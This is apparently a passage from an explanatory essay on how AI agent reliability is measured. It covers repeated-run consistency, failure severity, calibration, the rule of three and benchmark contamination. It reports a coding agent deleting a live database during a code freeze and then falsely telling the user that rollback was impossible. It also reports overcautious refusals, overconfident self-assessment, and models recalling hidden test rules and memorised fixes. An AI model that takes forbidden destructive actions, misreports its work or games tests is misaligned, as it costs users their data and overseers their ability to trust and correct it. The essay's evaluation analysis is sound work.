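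The two kinds of failure also respond differently to training. Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on separate tasks of the same kind, and its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, the difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically clear, and at pass@20 they scored almost the same. The training seems to have helped the model succeed more often on tasks it could already do sometimes, but to have helped little on tasks it never completed. On the bank's support tasks, the average rose by 14.5 percentage points, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, probably by chance in some cases.

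### Humanity's First Exam

Business tasks are hard, so some inconsistency on them is unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether models are consistent on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

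The Google team started from failures that people had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four runs. The researchers then wrote four variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This produced 315 families of five prompts.

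Four people then answered the original question in each family, with pen and paper but no calculator, web search or AI. The team dropped 64 families in which fewer than three of the four people were right. It dropped another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. It then removed one variant from each remaining family, usually the easiest one for models. That left 136 families of four near-identical prompts, 544 in all, and 58% of the prompts include a picture. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in these families.

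Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools, each at its highest tested reasoning setting. The researchers estimated pass^4 for each prompt from the six runs and multiplied the four results in each family:

family pass^4 = pass^4 (prompt 1) × … × pass^4 (prompt 4).

This is the probability that a model gets 16 answers right, four to each of the four prompts. Here are the five best models and two others:

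| | One try (pass@1) | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

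The top five agents score 96% to 98% on one try but average 85.8% on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from constant failures, meaning prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from variation between runs. The split differs a lot between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so nearly all of its failures are constant. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's are 31 points apart, because it got many prompts right in some runs and wrong in others.

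Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of underlying ability, because in nearly every family, each leading model gets at least one of the 16 answers right. This conclusion seems too generous. A model that always answers three of a family's prompts correctly and never the fourth would meet that standard, but asking it the fourth prompt again wouldn't help. Something close to this happens often, since among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts.

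Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 runs, but gave only 11 wrong answers across the other three prompts. The team had checked the variant by hand and found that its logic and reference answer were correct. So the models have the general skill, but some detail of that variant causes most of them to fail.

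Most of these details are visual. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) or by miscounting (23%). Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, so a high share was likely anyway, but the models also do worse on those prompts. The nine leading models score 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

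Extra reasoning helps with text far more than with vision. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Reasoning for longer can help a model catch a slip in a calculation, but apparently does little to correct a misread picture. The benefit also varies between models, and Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall.

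### Testing the exam

The team kept only prompts that some model had failed, so leading models would surely score higher than 85.8% on a random sample of easy questions. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts. The filter therefore didn't target those 16 directly, but they come from the same three companies as the models in the filter and may share their weaknesses.

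The comparison with people is incomplete too. Single raters scored 90.8% on the original questions, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on one try across all the prompts. Even the 90.8% is inflated, because the team had already removed the questions that people found hardest. More importantly, nobody asked a person to answer all four prompts in a family four times each. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on every attempt, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do much better, since someone who has worked out an answer can give it again. But without that measurement, the exam can't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

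All four human raters got the original question right in 86 of the 136 families, and the models do no better in those families. Across the 18 models, the gap between getting at least one of the 16 answers right and getting all 16 right ranges from 7.0 to 80.6 points there, compared with 7.6 to 80.1 points in the full set. Difficulty for humans therefore doesn't explain the models' failures, although four people each being right once doesn't show how often one person would be right 16 times.

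Refusals count as failures, and they occurred only in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs. Counting refusals and a few unfinished answers as correct would have raised its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4% and narrowed the gap to GPT-6.2 Astra from 29.4 points to 25. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a user, who gets no answer to a harmless question, but it means the score mixes overcautious safety filters with errors of perception.

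The exam also tests models on single questions, not agents. An agent could avoid some of these errors by enlarging part of a picture or writing a program to count letters. But it would also make many such judgements within one task, where a single error can spoil everything that follows. The exam is good evidence of a weakness in the models from which developers build agents, but the 20-run business tests are better evidence of how consistent the agents themselves are.

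### When every run has to succeed

Requiring 16 successes magnifies small error rates. If a model has the same chance e of an error on every answer, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 16 answers is

1 − (1 − e)¹⁶,

which is close to 16e when e is very small. An error rate of 1% becomes a 15% chance of failing the family, and 2% becomes 28%.

The real increase in failure rates was smaller because errors cluster on particular prompts. If errors had been spread evenly, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% success rate on one try would have become a family pass^4 of 70%, and Claude Opus 5.5's 91.2% would have become 23%. The actual figures were 92.4% and 63.0%, so the failure rates grew by factors of about 3.5 and 4.2, not 16. If certain prompts failed on every try and each belonged to a different family, the failure rate would grow by a factor of four, because each family has four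 prompts.

Much of the widening from 6.6 to 29.4 points is therefore arithmetic, as Kelly and colleagues expected. Ranking the 18 models by family pass^4 instead of one-try accuracy also changes little, since only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places. The business tasks give a better reason to measure consistency separately, because GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success but second by the number of tasks passed in all 20 runs.

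A sensible k is the number of times an agent will repeat a task before someone checks the work, and it need not be sixteen. If a company has an agent prepare the same kind of report every week and reviews the results once a quarter, pass^13 is about right, provided that one bad report would do real damage. Rabanser and colleagues also measure how much damage a failure does, which is a separate part of reliability.

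When failures are easy to spot and undo, as with well-tested code, pass@k is the more useful figure. In many business tasks, failures are harder to spot or undo, and a customer who sees nothing wrong has no reason to try again. Li and colleagues checked almost 80,000 failed runs and found that in 67% of them, the agent had changed the database and ended the conversation normally, with no error in the last tool response.

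pass^k also assumes that the same task comes up k times, which isn't how requests reach an airline. If four customers arrive with requests picked at random from the list of 100, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41%, whichever of the three agents serves them. For that question, raising the average to the kth power gives the right answer. Agent B's pass^4 of 80% applies to four customers who all bring the same request, and if that request is a refund, B will fail all four.

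## How harmful failures are and whether the agent flags them

A success rate counts every failure the same, whatever it costs. Suppose agents D and E both succeed in 95% of their runs. When D fails, it leaves the work unfinished, and somebody spends $10 worth of time finishing it. E usually fails in the same harmless way, but once in every 100 runs it deletes data worth $50,000. To compare the two agents, we can multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results:

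expected loss per run = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …

where qⱼ is the probability of a failure of kind j and cⱼ is its cost.

Agent D: 0.05 × $10 = $0.50

Agent E: 0.04 × $10 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $500.40

E's failures cost about a thousand times as much as D's, although the two have the same success rate. Raising the success rate might not help much. Removing all of E's harmless failures would raise its success rate to 99% but reduce its expected loss by only 40 cents a run. D could fail in half its runs and still lose only $5 a run on average.

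Expected loss suits a company that runs many tasks and can absorb any single loss, but one deletion could ruin a small firm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) argues against defining risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. An agent that wasted $500.40 in every run would have the same expected loss as E, but its owner would notice on the first day. Kaplan and Garrick proposed plotting, for each amount, the probability of losing at least that much. Both D and E have a 5% chance of losing at least $10 in a run. The chance of losing $50,000 is zero for D and 1% for E, which gives E a 63% chance of at least one deletion over 100 runs.

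### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

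The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. It wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and the rollback worked. A user who believed the agent might have lost the data for good, so the false report could have done as much harm as the deletion. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of the real cause, since the agent had also been wrong about the rollback.

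Replit responded mostly by changing the software around the model. Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. With those protections, the same mistake by the same model would do far less damage. The severity of a failure therefore depends on the agent's permissions and the available backups as well as the model.

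Developers also try to make the models themselves less destructive. Even an ordinary request like "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run a command that permanently deletes files. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI lists data destruction as a separate risk and describes training the model to avoid it.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as an example of what success rates miss. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They tested 15 models on 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026.

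| Dimension | What the researchers did | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | How similar the outcomes, actions and costs were |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, simulated faults in tool calls, and changed field names and date formats | Success rate after the change, divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1 |
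| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | How well confidence matched results |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules | How often the agent broke rules, and how badly |

Each score runs from 0 to 1. The overall score leaves out safety:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that success rates climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the tracker's 15 agents, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

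Whether this difference is small depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent scores 0.69 and the most reliable scores 0.87, so the shortfall from a perfect score drops by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that a straight-line projection would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe that projection, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. By that standard, the gap between the two agents is well under half of one tenfold cut.

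The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and another scaffold could have given different results. The choice of measures is partly subjective. For models that allow it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

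### Consistency and robustness

The main measure of consistency compares the outcomes of repeated runs. If p̂ᵢ is the share of runs that succeed on task i, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over many runs, the three airline agents that average 80% would score 0.36 (A), 1 (B) and 0.60 (C). Agent B scores highest on this measure, as it does on pass^k, despite its failed refunds, so reports should give the success rate alongside it.

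With only five runs per task, the measure makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% will often give the same result in four or even all five runs, so it scores 0.20 on average instead of 0. Even with this upward bias, the 15 agents score only 0.55 to 0.87. Each task with mixed results loses between 0.64 and 0.96 of a point. The most consistent agent therefore had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and the least consistent on roughly 47% to 70%.

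These scores are higher than the 30% to 75% in the earlier version of the study, partly because Princeton corrected the original formula, which mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their costs also varied, especially on GAIA, which makes budgeting harder. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

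On robustness, most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format. Rewording the task lowered scores more, though the effect varied by benchmark. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several did much worse on reworded GAIA questions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid sequences of actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search.

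Both results are less certain than they look. The team simulated faults in 20% of tool calls, but in the paper's printed procedure, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. Only about one fault in ten would reach the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls, so the scores may be high because the test was easy.

GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and they did not always keep the task the same. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. If other rewordings left out details instead, some of the drop on GAIA would reflect changed questions rather than sensitivity to wording.

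### Calibration and discrimination

A failure does less harm if the agent warns the user about it. Users often get no other warning, as in most of the failed runs that Li and colleagues checked. Rabanser and colleagues therefore asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and compared the ratings with the results in two ways.

Calibration measures whether the stated percentages are right on average. An agent that is well calibrated succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. The researchers sort the runs into groups with similar confidence and calculate

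calibration = 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate,

where larger groups count for more. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher when the agent succeeds. To calculate it, take every possible pair of one successful run and one failed run:

discrimination = share of pairs in which the successful run has the higher confidence.

Guessing scores 0.5. Statisticians call this measure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

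An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. One always states 70% confidence, while the other states 90% when it has succeeded and 60% when it has failed.

| | Always states 70% | States 90% or 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier-based score | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The agent that always states 70% has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 failures. The other agent's percentages are wrong, yet a company could send every result below 75% to an employee and catch all 30. The last row shows the score the study uses for predictability, which is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This score is higher when confidence is well calibrated and when it separates failures from successes.

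Recent models are better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude models are the best calibrated. Discrimination has improved less reliably. It has generally risen on τ-bench, but it started so low that for most models, setting aside the least confident runs still works no better than setting aside runs at random. On GAIA, it has barely improved and has fallen for some of the newest models. The agent with the highest success rate in the tracker (80.0%) has a discrimination score of only 0.54.

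Some of the gain in calibration may come from rising success rates rather than better self-assessment. A model that always states 75% confidence becomes well calibrated once it succeeds 75% of the time, without getting any better at recognizing its mistakes. The tracker's data fits this explanation, since the seven agents with success rates above 60% have calibration scores between 0.74 and 0.93, while the six below 50% score between 0.36 and 0.77.

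Harder tasks are a useful check because an agent that knows its limits should state lower confidence on them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each proposed fix and estimated the chance that it was correct. For comparison, another agent made an estimate before any work began.

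| | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination after | Discrimination before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and seeing the finished work did not help them tell good fixes from bad ones. They did slightly better before seeing it, though 100 tasks are too few to establish a real difference. A plausible-looking fix seems to reassure the reviewing agent.

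Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect fixes by almost the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. With the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for incorrect fixes, but the difference could be due to chance.

Agents show the same overconfidence while working on long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence halfway through was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip checking its work, at least on tasks it often fails.

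### Safety as a separate score

The safety part of the Princeton study covers how agents behave during a run as well as the result. An airline agent might change the right booking but skip the identity check. A grader that checks only the database would pass that run, but the study counts it as a violation. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked the runs for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and customers talking the agent out of a policy.

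The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are. A run's most serious violation gets a weight of 0.25 if it is low-grade, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Then

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average weight in those runs).

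Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of overall reliability because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement, so that good consistency cannot make up for a deleted database.

The reasoning is sound, but the safety score is itself an average, so it also hides how harmful failures are. An agent that commits a violation of the worst grade in 1% of its runs scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits only violations of the mildest grade, in 4% of its runs (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99). If we count unfinished work as a violation of the mildest grade, agent D scores 0.9875 and agent E scores 0.98, despite the thousandfold difference in expected loss. The weights cause much of this, because the worst grade counts only four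 times as much as the mildest, while the loss from E's deletion is 5,000 times the loss from an unfinished task.

The paper cites Kaplan and Garrick for its safety formula, even though they wrote that a single number cannot convey risk. They would instead report how often each level of damage occurs. The Princeton team also publishes a chart of τ-bench violations by severity, which is more useful to a buyer than the combined score.

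The average severity is also hard to interpret. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate. In the tracker, though, ten of the 15 agents have an average weight of 0.5 or more in runs with violations. An average of 0.5 could mean that every violation was medium, or that there was one violation of the worst grade for every two of the mildest. GPT-4o assigned the grades, and the researchers list their reliance on an AI judge as a limitation.

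### Would a more capable agent make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, as the three airline agents do. Some people argue that developers should simply raise the success rate and let reliability follow, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, can truthfully state 100% confidence every time and does no harm by failing. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve.

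The success rate an agent needs depends on how much harm its failures do. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues suggest 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes are serious, and doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Agent E would need the upper end of that range, because its expected loss from deletions falls to 50 cents a run only if it deletes the data no more than once in 100,000 runs. A drafting assistant whose user reads everything before sending it could be useful at 90%.

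The objection is stronger for consistency than for severity. As an agent's success rate approaches 100%, its results must become more consistent because few failures remain. Those failures could still be the most harmful ones, and the success rate would not show it.

### The rule of three

A company might try to establish that an agent rarely deletes data by running it many times and counting deletions. If the agent deletes data with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

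(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Runs without a harmful failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
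|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single harmful failure raises the number of runs needed to about 4,700. A test of 100 runs would probably not distinguish D from E, because E has a 37% chance of completing it without deleting anything. Showing that deletions happen less than once in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 clean runs.

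*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of the interfaces through which agents act on networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

Most benchmarks are much too small to rule out rare disasters. Each agent in the Princeton study made 130 runs on τ-bench under normal conditions. Even if an agent had broken no rules in any of them, the upper bound on its rate of rule-breaking would be about 2.3%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic, so a small test is likely to miss the failures that matter most. Ordinary pass-or-fail scores don't even give the number of disasters, which is needed to calculate a bound, because they record a deleted database and an unfinished task as the same zero.

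An evaluator could reach 3,000 runs by having the agent attempt 50 tasks 60 times each, but would learn little about how it handles other requests. If an agent deletes data only during a code freeze, and no task includes one, repeating the tasks will never reveal the failure. To bound the rate of harmful failures in actual use, the evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks drawn at random from the work the agent will do.

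Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to calculate how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful outputs. If a model's rate of harmful outputs is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur compared eight safety test sets with this standard and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

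Evaluators can learn more from each run by creating the conditions in which a dangerous agent is likely to fail. Suppose that in a simulated code freeze, unsafe agents delete the database 90% of the time and safe ones 10%. By Kaur's reasoning, one run without a deletion divides the odds that the agent is unsafe by nine. This method works only for dangers somebody has thought of, and it doesn't measure how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

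Engineers in older fields don't rely on clean runs alone either. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and confirming that by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers also analyse how failures could arise and limit the damage. A company using agent E could do the same by keeping backups. If restoring the data cost $50, E's expected loss would fall from about $500 a run to $0.90, even if it deleted the database just as often.

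## Why fixed test sets stop measuring general ability

A benchmark shows only how an agent does on the tasks it contains, even if the evaluator repeats every task, checks whether the agent succeeds each time and weights failures by severity. A claim of general ability is mostly about tasks outside the benchmark. Published benchmarks are a weak guide to performance on those tasks, and they tend to get weaker the longer developers use them.

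The argument runs as follows.

1. No list can hold every task, so the listed tasks support the claim only if success on them goes together with success elsewhere.
2. When people compare models by their scores on a published list, developers gain a reason to improve on those tasks in particular.
3. Developers can get that improvement by adding training data for those tasks, and this need not help with any others.

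The score can then go up with little change in general ability.

### Coverage and bought skill

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe the coverage problem in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

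Raji and colleagues compared this museum with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks in English. Researchers treated high scores on these benchmarks as progress in general vision or language understanding, although no theory of vision or language had determined their contents. Over 100 of the 1,000 categories in the usual version of ImageNet are dog breeds. Raji and colleagues wanted to keep benchmarks but have each one test a specific ability in a stated setting, alongside audits and close study of errors.

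School exams cover very little of what pupils will later do, but they still predict some of it, because people who learn one subject well tend to learn others well. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why it is unsafe to generalize from a machine's test score in the same way. A person who plays chess well had to learn it using abilities that are useful for much else, whereas a chess program can beat every human player and do nothing else, because its programmers supplied the knowledge and computing power for that one game.

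Chollet therefore separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a system that is poor at learning. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)],

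where prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts on a task, experience is what it takes in while learning, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test goes beyond that experience. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of airline conversations. One has read the policy and ten examples, while the other has practised on a million simulated conversations. They have the same skill, but the measure rates the first agent far higher. τ-bench would give both of them 80%.

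Nobody can calculate this measure for a commercial agent, because the full definition uses quantities that no program can compute exactly, and outsiders don't know what most models were trained on. An airline may not care whether an agent's skill at airline tasks came from training data bought for those tasks. The distinction matters once the agent meets a task for which nobody bought any data. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, whose latest version is ARC-AGI-3, to present agents with such tasks.

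### Training on the test

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task cleaned version of SWE-bench, and asked other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It found many faulty tasks and signs of contamination, where models had trained on the tasks or their solutions.

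GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them came from the web framework Django, and its hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the set. GPT-5 was given the human-written fix and had 15 turns to get each model to reproduce details of it, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers, when given only a task's ID number.

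That experiment shows that leaks exist in models from three companies, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks they affect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts split each task description into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, from broadest to most specific, without letting it see the project's code. After each round, the experts judged whether the model had produced details of the task that nobody had told it. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests.

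The 18% figure is more reliable. The experts also counted naming the right file or function as recall, but a model that knows Django well could sometimes infer these from the description.

A model that remembers a task may still be able to solve it without the memory. Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the fault without changing what it did. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same changes did not lower success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so the changes themselves do not seem to make tasks harder. Familiarity therefore added perhaps 6 to 14 points to these models' scores, which is a lot on a leaderboard but far less than the 65% figure might suggest.

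A very small experiment also suggests that models can recall some benchmark fixes from memory. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, each in five separate sessions. On two Django tasks, the model wrote the same fix, character for character, in all five sessions, within about six seconds and with no analysis. On another task, it analysed the problem and wrote a different fix in each session, although Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted the original code from memory in OpenAI's experiment.

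The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since discrediting a contaminated benchmark also discredits rivals' scores on it. However, OpenAI's own model also reproduced the answers from memory, and Chen and colleagues independently found the same problem.

### Leaks into base models and hidden tests

Contamination can already be present in the base model that a developer turns into an assistant or agent. A base model has completed only the first and largest stage of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four public base models. The researchers gave each model a test question with some solved examples and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next questions of the same test in order, with their answers. It also reproduced a typing error in one programming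 problem.

The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer without being given them in the prompt. By this rule, 96% of HumanEval (short programming problems) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) had leaked to ERNIE. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and 0.8%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

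| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the correction, ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its corrected average surely underestimates its ability, because it would have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The correction also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter tests, yet only 6% of it counts as leaked in ERNIE under the strict rule, probably because its reference solutions differ from HumanEval's. Hy3 and DeepSeek keep almost their whole scores, which is encouraging.

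Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, checks each result with tests that the agent has no access to during a run. These tests are public, however, so they can end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker in which the agent model Kimi K3.1 Pro output rules from the hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers repeated the experiment, an automatic judge found apparent recall on nine of 63 tasks for the newer model and one for the older.

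One of these tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included a vocal range for each part. The hidden test requires these ranges, but the instructions don't mention them. This is weak evidence on its own, because the model could have learned the standard ranges from harmony textbooks. The better evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following hidden rules after the experimenters edited tasks to contradict them.

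### Training on imitations of the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train for the test. It can write thousands of similar tasks, teach the model the expected answer format, or reward whatever seems to get high scores from the grader. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this benchmaxxing. Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for copies of test questions, which doesn't detect this kind of training.

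Some of the resulting improvement is real. The model that Li and colleagues trained on business tasks like those in their test succeeded more often, and a company with that kind of work would benefit. But the model's general ability may not have risen as much, and readers cannot tell how much of the new score came from practice on similar tasks. MaxxBench tests for one sign of narrow practice, a drop in performance on altered versions of familiar tasks.

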